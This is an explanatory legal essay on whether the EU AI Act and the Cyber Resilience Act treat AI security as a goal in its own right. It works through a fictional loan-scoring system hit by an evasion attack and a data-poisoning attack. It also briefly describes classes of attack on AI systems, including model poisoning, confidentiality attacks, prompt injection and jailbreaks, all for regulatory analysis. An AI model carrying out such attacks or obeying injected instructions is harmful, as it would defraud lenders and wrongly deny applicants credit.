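# Security as a Separate Regulatory Objective for High-Risk AI Systems

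## What does it mean for a high-risk AI system to be secure?

An AI system is secure when it keeps working as it should while somebody deliberately tries to manipulate it, shut it down or get secrets out of it. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) makes that resistance a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, which include software for sorting job applications, marking exams and rating borrowers. The Act justifies its duties mainly by the need to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, meaning the rights in the EU Charter, such as privacy, equality and property. On that reasoning, security is a means of protecting people, and a system should resist attack because an attack might harm someone. A legislator could also treat security as an end in itself and require it even where nobody can show that a person would be harmed. The choice affects what a company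 has to test, which losses it has to consider and which attacks it has to report.

### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, including social scoring, and allows high-risk uses under strict requirements. Some other systems, such as chatbots, must meet transparency requirements, and most AI, such as spam filters, faces almost no requirements.

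According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the first step is to establish whether the software is an AI system under the Act and what purpose its maker has stated for it. The European Commission's *Article 6* then sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk.

One way an AI system can be high-risk is through product law. The system must be a safety component of a product regulated by certain EU laws, such as a medical device, toy or lift, or be such a product itself, and the product must also have to pass a check by an outside body before sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed this route. A component now has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property. A component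 without such a function still counts if its failure would endanger people or property, but software that only adds convenience or speed does not.

The other way a system can count as high-risk is through Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in recruitment, creditworthiness, the pricing of life and health insurance, education, biometrics, policing and migration, among other areas. A provider can exempt a listed system if the system poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that judgement, and the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

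These requirements do not bind anyone yet. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because the technical standards and the national authorities were both late. The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

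### Who has to do what

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the two main roles. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. Most duties about how a system is built, including security, fall on the provider.

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) broke the articles on high-risk systems into 87 requirements and had four raters classify each one. Most required providers to run a process or produce a document, and only a minority dealt directly with risks specific to AI.

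The requirements that do concern AI risks are broad. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of security but doesn't quantify it. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a technical standard. Once the Commission has accepted it, the law presumes that a company following the standard complies. Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't must show in another way that it complies. The original request set a deadline of 30 April 2025, but Schnitzer and colleagues still described the work as unfinished in September 2026.

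A conformity assessment is the check, before sale, that a system meets the requirements. An outside organisation, called a notified body, carries it out for some systems. According to a recital of the Omnibus, within Annex III this currently applies only to biometric systems. Providers of the other systems listed there do the check themselves. In either case, the provider then signs the EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. So for most listed uses no outsider has to test the system's resistance to attack before it goes on sale, and much depends on what the standards will require providers to test.

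### An invented loan scorer

A fictional software company builds a system that scores applicants for personal loans, and in 2028 it starts selling the system to a consumer lender. The company trained the model on several years of past loans and retrains it twice a year on new repayment records, some of them from an outside data supplier. The system takes in each applicant's form and recent bank transactions and returns a score from 0 to 100. The lender approves anyone who scores above 60.

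The software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. The system is high-risk because assessing creditworthiness is on the list. The exemption does not apply because rating people's finances from their personal data is profiling.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The Act groups three properties in one provision, which the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces. The simplest is accuracy, which is how often the system gets the answer right. For the loan scorer, that means how well its scores separate people who will repay from those who won't. The provider must declare the system's level of accuracy and the metric used in the instructions for use.

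Robustness is resilience to unintended errors, faults and unusual conditions. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine, whose images differ slightly from the training data, so the model performs worse. A loan-scoring model could also become less accurate in a recession, when people with no history of missed payments start to default. The Act also mentions feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs shape its later inputs. For example, a loan-scoring model that rejects nearly everyone in some group will collect almost no evidence that the group repays.

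In the Act, cybersecurity means resilience to deliberate attempts by unauthorised third parties to change a system's use, outputs or performance. An accidental fault and an attack may make the loan scorer produce the same wrong score, but only the attack is intended to.

Machine-learning researchers use "adversarial robustness" for resistance to inputs or data that an attacker has designed to cause errors, but the AI Act puts most of that under cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues trace the mismatch through the drafting history. The 2019 ethics guidelines behind the Act placed resistance to attack under technical robustness, and the Commission's first draft of the law moved it to cybersecurity. They also object that the EU's older Cybersecurity Act covers both accidents and attacks, so the AI Act splits a concept that EU law had treated as one. The split is also awkward in practice. False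 repayment records in the scorer's training data are a robustness problem if a clerk mistyped them and a cybersecurity problem if a saboteur planted them, and the provider may never find out which happened.

The duty applies to the whole system, not just the trained model inside it. That helps providers, because models are hard to secure. The Commission's Joint Research Centre concluded in JRC (2023) that a system can comply despite the limited techniques for securing models, if other measures around the model reduce the risk. For the loan scorer, such a measure might be a human check on large loans. The Centre also warned that compliance may not be feasible for some high-risk systems built on newer AI techniques.

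### What attackers go after

Security engineers traditionally sort attacks by the property they break. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the system's data and inner workings. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data, the model or its outputs. Availability means that the system is usable when someone needs it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, uses nearly the same scheme, with privacy in place of confidentiality. Five kinds of attack matter most for what follows.

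- Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It may spoil the model's results across the board or only for particular cases.
- Model poisoning has a similar effect but works through the model itself, or through a ready-made component that the provider builds on. The provider may inherit the fault without having touched any bad data.
- Evasion alters an input so that a finished model gives the output the attacker wants. A well-known demonstration made a vision system take a stop sign for a speed-limit sign.
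- Confidentiality attacks draw out what the system should keep to itself. An attacker might learn whether a given person's records were in the training data, or obtain a working copy of the model.
- Prompt injection affects systems built on language models. Text that the system should treat as mere content, such as a line in an uploaded document, acts on it as an instruction, and the system does something its operator never asked for.

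The Act's list of AI-specific attacks does not name prompt injection, though the phrase "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" probably covers it. The hypothetical scorer would be vulnerable to this attack only if the lender added a language model to read documents such as letters from employers.

The same type of attack can compromise different security properties. Poisoning that makes every score useless is an attack on availability, because the lender has to stop using the system. Poisoning that shifts only a few chosen people's scores is an attack on integrity and is much harder to spot.

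Now suppose that two things happen to the loan scorer.

Attack A is an evasion attack. A group of fraudsters works out what the system classifies as a safe borrower and shapes its applications to fit. They apply in their own names, so they steal nobody's identity. The system approves 200 loans of €5,000 each, the fraudsters repay none of them, and the lender loses €1 million. The attack doesn't cause any honest applicant to be refused, and no personal data leaks.

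Attack B is data poisoning. Somebody plants false records in the repayment data that make people in one district of the city look like much worse risks than they are. After the next retraining, honest applicants from that district who would have scored 70 score 50, and the lender turns them down. Some of them needed the money for a car to get to work. The lender barely notices, because it loses only the interest on loans it never made.

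A security engineer would see the two attacks as closely related. In both, an outsider has made the scorer give wrong answers, so its integrity has failed, and the engineer would want to fix both. A lawyer who starts from people's rights would see an obvious victim in attack B but would have to look harder for one in attack A.

### Three tests for a separate objective

Security is a derivative objective when a law requires it only as a means to protect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and a separate objective when the law requires it for its own sake, whether or not such harm is shown. Official statements don't always make clear which is meant. In *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a presentation from the European AI Office, Jugel states that a high-risk system that isn't cybersecure is by definition not safe under the Act. This could mean that security is part of safety, and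 so derivative, but it could equally mean that an authority need not prove any danger to a person, which comes close to a separate duty. It is more useful to examine how a law operates, using three tests.

One test of whether security is a separate objective is whether the duty applies when there is no risk to persons. Suppose the loan scorer's only weakness is the one behind attack A. If security is derivative, the provider can argue to the authorities that no duty covers this flaw, because it costs lenders money but hurts no one; if security is separate, the duty applies anyway. Applying the test requires distinguishing two ways a law may use risk to persons: to decide which systems it covers, and to decide what it requires of them. The scorer could be covered because of dangers like attack B and then have to withstand attack A as well.

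The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but it does not specify whose harm counts. If attack A has a one in ten chance of happening each year, the lender's expected loss is 0.1 × €1,000,000, or €100,000 a year. An assessment that includes the lender's losses can justify spending up to roughly that amount each year on a defence that stops the attack. If only harm to natural persons counts, attack A has a severity of zero, so its risk is zero however likely it is, and a provider with a limited budget will spend all of it on preventing attack B.

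The AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", which it defines by outcome: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A breach alone is not enough. If the provider of the scorer discovers the planted records the day before the retrained model goes live and throws them out, somebody has got in, but no applicant has been refused and none of the listed outcomes has occurred. Attack B, if it succeeded, might well count as an infringement of rights, especially if the district's residents mostly belong to one ethnic group. Whether Attack A would count depends on whether a lender's bad loans are "harm to property". Even if no one had to report anything, an authority might have the power to order a weakness fixed or to fine the provider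 for it.

The tests can give different results for different parts of the same law. For example, a law could require every provider to defend against attack A, but ignore the lender's €1 million when it ranks risks and require a report only after an applicant has been harmed. Security would then be a separate objective at the design stage and a derivative one afterwards. The tests also don't determine how much resistance is enough, which depends on whether anyone can measure it.

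## What does the EU AI Act protect when it requires security?

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attack, but its statement of purpose does not mention security. Article 1, as reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter I*, aims to improve the internal market, widen the use of trustworthy AI and support innovation, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights "against the harmful effects of AI systems in the Union". Under that wording, the AI system is the source of the danger. In attack A, the danger comes from fraudsters, who abuse the loan scorer to get 200 loans and repay none of them.

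"Safety" in Article 1 may cover slightly more than it appears to in English. The French text uses *sécurité* and the German text uses *Sicherheit*, either of which can mean safety or security, and all language versions of an EU law carry equal weight. This is weak evidence, though, because both versions use a separate word for cybersecurity in Article 15. The operative articles are better evidence, but they don't all support the same reading.

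### Coverage depends on harm to people

Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm to natural persons, without considering harm to companies. Suppose the provider of the loan scorer also sells a tool that copies applicants' paper forms into the lender's database. The provider can probably exempt this tool because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider would then have no duty under Article 15 to prevent tampering, even though a criminal who tampered with the tool might cost the lender as much as attack A does.

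Legislators made a similar choice for regulated products in the Digital Omnibus of July 2026. A product's AI can be high-risk if the product needs an outside check, but under the new Article 6(1c), checks required solely because of risks other than health and safety don't count. The legislators gave radio spectrum and electromagnetic interference as examples, but the wording is broad enough to include network security. If a connected device needs an outside check only because it might be easy to hack, that check presumably doesn't make its AI high-risk.

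Recital 55, which explains the Annex III entry on critical infrastructure, separates security from safety more sharply. The passage, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" from the class of safety components. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk. An AI system that monitors the same centre's network for intruders is not, at least under that entry, and the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports the same distinction in the Commission's draft guidelines on classification. So unless the intrusion detector is high-risk on other grounds, Article 15 doesn't require its provider to make it resist attack, even though intruders have a reason to disable it.

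The exclusion in recital 55 covers only critical infrastructure components with no purpose besides cybersecurity. Recitals aren't strictly binding either, though Nolte and colleagues note that the EU's Court of Justice has treated them as highly authoritative. Under the Omnibus, a component whose failure endangers people or property now counts as a safety component whatever its purpose, and the provider of an intrusion detector for a waterworks might struggle to explain why its failure endangers nobody. The legislators may also simply have wanted to spare defensive tools the paperwork, in which case the exclusion is poor evidence of how much they valued security. Still, recital 55 distinguishes safety from security, which weakens Jugel's claim that a high-risk system that isn't cybersecure is by definition not safe.

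### The duty itself doesn't mention a victim

Once a system is classified as high-risk, Article 15(5) requires it to withstand manipulation by "unauthorised third parties", in the wording of the European Commission's copy. The Article does not make this duty depend on whether the attempt would hurt anybody. The duty applies to attempts by both a fraudster who wants a loan and a saboteur who wants to ruin a district's credit. Article 15(5) also lists inputs designed to make the model err, which is a fair description of attack A.

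A provider could still argue that the fraudsters aren't "unauthorised", because they apply in their own names and anyone may apply for a loan. The better answer is probably that the lender authorised them to apply but not to manipulate the score. Nolte and colleagues take a similar view of jailbreaks, in which a user gets a language model to bypass its safety rules. They place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity, even though the user is often entitled to use the model. Insiders are a harder case. If an employee of the scorer's provider planted the false repayment records in attack B, the employee wouldn't obviously be a "third party", and Article 15(5) might not cover the attack.

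Article 15(5) also calls for particular measures against "AI specific vulnerabilities", a term the Act leaves undefined. Nolte and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which hand-written rules replace the AI model. If the vulnerability disappears, it was specific to AI. By this test, Attack B is specific to AI, since hand-written rules have no training data to poison. Attack A may not be, because a fraudster who learned the rules of a traditional scoring table could tailor an application to those too. Yet Attack A is a form of evasion, which the Act lists among the AI-specific attacks. A provider would gain little by arguing that the weakness isn't specific to AI, because the general duty to be resilient also covers ordinary vulnerabilities.

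So Article 15 applies to the loan scorer even when no person is at risk. The provider can't excuse the weakness behind attack A by showing that only the lender loses money, but it can argue about how much resistance to attack the article requires.

### How much resistance the provider owes

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under the later paragraphs, a system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults but only "resilient" against attackers. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the robustness duty is stricter than the cybersecurity duty, perhaps because faults are mostly within the provider's control and attackers are not.

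Nolte and colleagues' reading is more plausible than the alternative, in which "as resilient as possible" concedes that providers can only do their best, while plain "resilient" means they must guarantee results. Article 15(5) requires only that the technical solutions be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues also point out that nobody can foresee every attack, and that attackers adapt to each new defence. A duty of perfect resistance would therefore be impossible to meet.

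For attack A, a lot depends on the meaning of "risks". The Act's general definition of risk doesn't specify whose harm counts, but Article 9 of the adopted text, the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), requires the provider to identify and estimate the risks that the system can pose to health, safety or fundamental rights, take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 9 also mentions "other risks" that come to light after sale, but the measures it requires are for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Nolte and colleagues read the Act as addressing only those three kinds of risk.

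A hypothetical example shows how this affects a security budget. Suppose there is a one in twenty chance each year that somebody poisons the scorer's training data, and that 300 honest applicants would then be refused a loan. The expected number of wrongful refusals is 0.05 × 300, or 15 a year. Checking incoming records cuts the chance to one in 200 and the expected refusals to 1.5 a year, and the provider decides whether that is acceptable. Attack A causes no wrongful refusals with or without a defence, so even a very cheap defence achieves nothing by this measure.

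If a lender's loss of its own money counted as a fundamental-rights risk, almost any theft would count, and the limit in Article 9 would exclude very little. A lender might still argue for this reading, because the Charter's right to property protects companies too, and Article 9, unlike Article 6(3), isn't confined to natural persons.

A better reason for the provider not to ignore attack A is that risk alone doesn't set the required level of security. Article 15(5) also refers to "relevant circumstances", which Nolte and colleagues take to include any known or foreseeable circumstance that may affect cybersecurity. Organised loan fraud is one. Article 8 adds another factor, the generally acknowledged state of the art. If most makers of loan-scoring software compare applications with one another to catch suspiciously similar batches, a provider that doesn't is behind the state of the art,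 regardless of who bears the loss. An authority would find it harder to insist on an expensive defence that hardly anyone uses. On this reading, the provider must provide ordinary industry protection against attack A, plus whatever extra protection against attack B the danger to applicants justifies.

How resilient a system looks also depends on what its provider measures. Researchers often measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on normal data with its accuracy on altered data, and Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under one accuracy metric than another. Suppose the scorer handles 10,000 applications and normally gets 9,000 right, or 90%. If 200 fraudsters whom it would have refused now get through, it gets 8,800 right, or 88%. Accuracy falls by only two points even though all 200 attempts succeeded. The Act leaves the choice of accuracy metric to the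 provider. It also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness "and any other relevant performance metrics", without naming cybersecurity.

The level must also hold over time, because systems have to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle. Nolte and colleagues find that the Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle". They suggest that low variance in a metric over time could count as consistent, but concede that the acceptable amount depends on context. If a maker retrains its scorer every six months, one security test before the first sale is clearly too little, because each retraining is a new opportunity for attack B.

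### Technical solutions and organisational measures

Providers must take "technical and organisational measures" to make systems robust, but Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues contrast this with the EU's data protection regulation and the NIS 2 Directive, which covers the security of important services. Both laws also require organisational measures for security.

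The omission of organisational measures could matter more for attack B than any technical detail. The obvious precautions are organisational, such as vetting the outside company that supplies repayment records and restricting who may change them. Nolte and colleagues leave open whether the concept of cybersecurity already includes such measures. They observe that deployers must take organisational measures to use a system as instructed. This reduces the problem, but it doesn't help much here because the lender has no control over the training data. Article 17 probably helps more, since it requires the provider to run a quality management system with procedures for acquiring and handling data.

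Nolte and colleagues' objection that the AI Act splits a concept the older EU Cybersecurity Act keeps whole also matters in practice. The Cybersecurity Act defines cybersecurity as the activities needed to protect network and information systems, their users and other people affected by cyberthreats. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system certified under the Cybersecurity Act is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. A provider can therefore meet those requirements through a law that protects computer systems as such. It isn't clear how the AI Act's narrower definition fits with a certificate that covers both accidents and attacks, and Nolte and colleagues expect regulatory ambiguity.

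### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 of the Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. The duty applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could have a significant impact on the market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

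Nolte and colleagues ask whether "adequate" demands less than the "appropriate" level required for high-risk systems. The two levels are probably the same, although "adequate" might suggest a lower one in ordinary English, where it means good enough. The French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use one word in both places, and recital 115 uses both English words in a single sentence.

The duty has to cover different dangers, however. Recital 115 lists model theft, unauthorised release, the circumvention of safety measures and accidental leakage. Someone who steals a model's parameters hasn't altered any output and may not have harmed anyone yet. Stealing a copy of the loan scorer fits the general wording of Article 15 badly, because the original still works as before, although the article's list of AI-specific attacks does include attacks on confidentiality. Under Article 55, theft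 is one of the main dangers to prevent. The drafters also departed from their own division between accidents and attacks by including accidental leakage.

Article 55 requires security because of systemic risk, so security is not quite a separate objective there. But systemic risk is much broader than harm to identifiable people. It covers security and society as a whole, and no one has to show that a particular theft would injure anybody. Article 55 has no counterpart to the robustness duty. Nolte and colleagues found no explanation for this omission in the Act and suggest that the political negotiations may account for it, since the Commission's first draft didn't deal with general-purpose models.

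### When authorities hear about an attack and when they can act

The reporting duty returns to the protection of persons, since providers must report only incidents that lead to one of the harms the Act lists. An incident counts if it leads to such a harm "directly or indirectly", so attack B is not excluded just because a human loan officer signed the refusals.

Reporting deadlines range from two to fifteen days, depending on the severity and type of incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). Article 73 sets a normal limit of fifteen days, which falls to ten after a death and to two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The period starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and the provider must report as soon as it has found a causal link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one.

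The European Commission gives early detection of risks as one aim of Article 73, but a reporting duty that arises only after harm is poorly suited to that aim. In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance on what counts as a serious incident. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) notes that the guidance also covers the overlap with reporting duties in other EU laws. The Act itself settles part of that overlap. If the provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under another law, the AI Act requires it to report only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations.

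Article 20 also requires a provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act to correct it at once and inform the deployers. The provider must also inform the authorities if the system presents a risk, which Article 79 defines as a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. So if the provider discovers the weakness behind attack A, it has to fix it and tell the lender, but it probably does not have to tell the authorities. If it discovers planted records the day before a retraining, no serious incident has happened, but the scorer may well present a risk to applicants' rights, in which case the provider should inform the authorities.

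Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to suspect such a risk evaluates the system's compliance and, if it finds a breach, orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days at most. Article 82 extends these powers to high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, and there the authority may also consider "other aspects of public interest protection". That phrase might cover a wave of such frauds against several banks, but hardly one lender's bad loans.

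None of this is necessary just to enforce Article 15. Providers must ensure that their systems meet the requirements, and failing to do so is an infringement. National authorities can demand that a product be corrected if it doesn't conform to EU law, without showing that it is dangerous. They can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office similar powers over the AI systems it supervises directly, including fines for infringing any applicable provision of the Act.

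For the two attacks, the duties and powers work out as follows.

| Duty or power | What sets it off | Attack A (fraudulent loans) | Attack B (poisoned records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider corrects the system | A breach of the Act | Yes, if defences were below the appropriate level | Yes, on the same condition |
| Provider warns authorities of a risk | Risk to persons' health, safety or rights | Probably not | Yes |
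| Provider reports a serious incident | A listed outcome | Only if the bad loans are serious harm to property | Yes, if the refusals infringe rights duties |
| Authority acts against a risky system | Risk to persons' health, safety or rights | Probably not | Yes |
| Authority acts against non-compliance | A breach of the Act | Yes, on the same condition as correction | Yes, on the same condition |

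The Act's results on the three tests are mixed. Its duty to be secure applies even when no person is harmed, so security is a separate objective there. Its risk assessment counts harm to persons and is therefore derivative, as are most of its warnings to the authorities. The practical weakness is in the last row for attack A, where the authority could act but nobody may have been required to inform it. The lender could complain, since Article 85 allows companies as well as individuals to do so, but it may not want to reveal that fraudsters can beat its credit checks. Even if the authority acts, the number of people affected and the damage they suffered help determine the fine.

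### Trustworthiness or product safety

Nolte and colleagues provide material for competing views of Article 15's purpose, and the choice between them affects how much protection against attack A is "appropriate".

One answer is product safety. According to recital 7, the Act's requirements exist to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and they work much like the requirements for toys or lifts. The Omnibus adds new evidence for this reading. Its Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 for a regulated product if another EU law gives equivalent protection "of health, safety or fundamental rights". Security isn't part of the comparison, so on paper a sectoral law with weaker rules on hacking might displace Article 15 if it protected patients or passengers equally well. The limit must also not reduce the Act's overall level of protection, but whether it does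 depends on what the Act protects.

Nolte and colleagues tie Article 15 to trustworthiness and to the EU's cybersecurity agenda. Under the 2019 ethics guidelines behind the Act, systems should behave reliably as intended as well as avoid unacceptable harm. A scorer that fraudsters can steer does not behave as intended, so on this reading attack A exposes a defect even if no applicant suffers. The link to the cybersecurity agenda is weaker because Nolte and colleagues support it with two Commission digital policy papers, which would carry much less weight in court than the Act's own articles. The Omnibus helps a little, since one of its recitals lists "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks inherent in AI systems, alongside bias and poor accuracy.

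Product safety explains more of the Act, including the exemption in Article 6(3), the risk assessment in Article 9 and the powers in Article 79. Trustworthiness better explains why Article 15(5) contains no condition about harm. A court that favoured product safety could still enforce Article 15 against the weakness behind attack A, but it would probably accept modest defences, whereas a court that favoured trustworthiness could require stronger ones.

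### Dates and other changes since the Omnibus

No court has had to choose yet, because Article 15 applies only from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The postponement covers only the rules on classification, the requirements for high-risk systems, and the obligations of providers and deployers. The articles on serious incidents and risky systems have applied since 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. Providers of high-risk systems must therefore report serious incidents, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet, so the reporting duty probably covers no systems until December 2027. Article 55 has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025.

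The exemption for older systems, which lasts until their design changes significantly, could matter more for the loan scorer. The scorer goes on sale in 2028, so the requirements apply from the start. If the company had sold its first copy in November 2027, it could have kept selling the same type without meeting Article 15. It's unclear whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change. If it doesn't, an older scorer could take in poisoned records twice a year, and the Act wouldn't require it to resist them.

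The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 9, 15, 55, 73 and 79. It moved machinery to a separate regime, under which the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. It also requires the Commission to publish guidelines by August 2027 on combining the Act with product legislation. The Commission can use its wider guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 to explain what "appropriate" security means, but only the legislators can change the duty.

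One amendment, the new Article 42(3), does concern cybersecurity directly. It repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products, under which a high-risk system that meets the conditions in that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The legislators describe the amendment as a way to make an existing rule more visible. Under this rule, some providers will meet their security duty under the AI Act by complying with a law that is mainly about product security.

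## Which laws already treat security as a goal of its own?

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), adopted in October, four months after the AI Act, treats security as a goal of its own. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, such as baby monitors, routers and business software. Article 1 describes the Act's subject as rules "to ensure the cybersecurity of such products" and does not mention health, safety or fundamental rights.

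Recital 1 justifies the law partly by the effects of cyberattacks on the economy, democracy, and the safety and health of consumers. Recital 9 adds that attackers can use an unimportant product as a way into others, a reason that doesn't depend on any particular victim. An office printer may hold nothing worth stealing, and its failure would injure nobody, but an intruder who controls it may be able to reach the payroll server. A law that required security only where a product's own failure hurts someone would exempt the printer.

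Kamara and Bassini argue in *The Cybersecurity and AI Nexus in the EU Digital Acquis* that cybersecurity in EU law is both a tool for protecting other things, such as privacy, and a regulatory target of its own. They illustrate its independent value with ransomware, where criminals lock a hospital or university out of its own systems.

### Risk as loss or disruption

Article 3(37) of the Cyber Resilience Act defines a cybersecurity risk as "the potential for loss or disruption caused by an incident". The size of the risk depends on both the size of the loss or disruption and the likelihood of the incident. The AI Act's calculation is similar, but the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't restrict whose loss counts.

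Suppose there is a one in five chance each year that an intruder shuts down the loan scorer for two days, and that each shutdown loses the lender €40,000 of business. The expected loss is 0.2 × €40,000, or €8,000 a year. Applicants only have to wait two days, so a provider that counts only harm to persons has little reason to pay for a defence, while one that also counts loss and disruption has reason to spend up to about €8,000 a year. The Cyber Resilience Act still covers harm to people, since Article 13(2) requires manufacturers to minimise the impact of incidents, "including in relation to the health and safety of users".

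Attack A, in which fraudsters shape their applications to get loans, fits the Cyber Resilience Act less easily. The Act uses the NIS 2 Directive's definition of "incident", which is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The fraudsters did not break into anything or change any stored data. A manufacturer could argue that the service worked as built and the fraudsters only fooled the model, while a lender would reply that a scorer has lost its integrity if outsiders can steer its results.

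For high-risk AI systems, recital 51 largely supports the lender's position that fooling a model is a security incident. Under it, the manufacturer's risk assessment should take into account attempts to alter the system's behaviour, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The recital doesn't extend to other AI products, such as spam filters, so their manufacturers would have more room to argue that fooling a model isn't a security incident.

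### What a product must be able to do

The general duty in Annex I is to ensure "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", which is no more precise than Article 15 of the AI Act. But Annex I also lists thirteen requirements, which apply where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows they are relevant. For the loan scorer, this means the default settings must be secure, only authorised staff may use it, and the software must record access to data and changes to it. The lender must also be able to delete its data permanently.

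Two of the requirements show that the law depends little on harm to persons. The duties to protect confidentiality and integrity cover data "personal or other", so manufacturers must protect the scorer's internal settings as well as applicants' bank records. They must also limit the damage their products could do to the availability of other people's devices and networks, even if the buyer never notices it.

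The requirement that products go on sale without "known exploitable vulnerabilities" could trouble AI providers most. Manufacturers of ordinary software can check its components against lists of known flaws and install the fixes, but manufacturers of machine-learning models often know that somebody could design an input to fool the model and have no fix that removes the weakness altogether. Read literally, the requirement might keep many models off the market.

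The definition gives manufacturers a possible defence, since a vulnerability counts as exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". If it takes 10,000 trial applications to learn to fool the scorer, and the lender accepts two a month from each person, the provider can argue that the weakness isn't exploitable in practice. That argument would fail if a fraudster could buy a copy of the software and practise on it in private. So the provider can't say whether it complies until it has a realistic threat model, meaning a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants.

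The Cyber Resilience Act also treats defensive tools differently from the AI Act. It puts intrusion detection systems in the upper class of its "important products", which face a stricter conformity assessment because other products and networks rely on them. By contrast, Recital 55 of the AI Act excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the critical-infrastructure entry.

The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act also differ in how they treat overlapping laws. The Cyber Resilience Act can give way to sectoral rules only if those rules achieve the same or a higher level of protection against the cybersecurity risks it covers. The Digital Omnibus leaves security out of the equivalent comparison for the AI Act.

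Technical standards are meant to supply the detail here too. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first came out on 18 November 2026, with more than 30 others in preparation. That standard sets out generic principles for managing security from design to decommissioning, so it probably won't specify how many evasion attempts a loan scorer should withstand.

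cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that a published standard doesn't give a company the presumption that it complies until the standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, and that none of the standards for this law had been cited there by July.

### Repairs for at least five years

The AI Act does not define a system's lifecycle, but the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected time in use if that is shorter. They must state the period's end date when they sell the product. If the provider sells the loan scorer to the lender in June 2028 and expects it to stay in use for eight years, the support period should reflect those eight years.

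During that time the manufacturer must keep a list of the software components in the product, test its security regularly and fix vulnerabilities without delay. Security updates are normally free, although a business buyer of tailor-made software can agree otherwise. Once a fix is available, the manufacturer must publish information about the vulnerability, but may delay this in justified cases to give users time to install the fix. It must also have a policy for receiving reports of flaws from outsiders. These duties apply whether or not a flaw has harmed anybody.

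The manufacturer must also check the components it buys in. This helps little with attack B, the planted repayment records, because the law defines a component as software or hardware, and software as computer code, so repayment records from an outside supplier are not components. A provider would have to deal with the supplier under the general risk assessment, or under the AI Act's rules on data and quality management.

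Retraining may also require a new conformity assessment, because a product that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as new. The Commission published guidance on this in July 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, an update doesn't usually count as substantial if it leaves the product's purpose unchanged and adds no new security risks. An update may count if it alters data flows in a way not foreseen in the original assessment.

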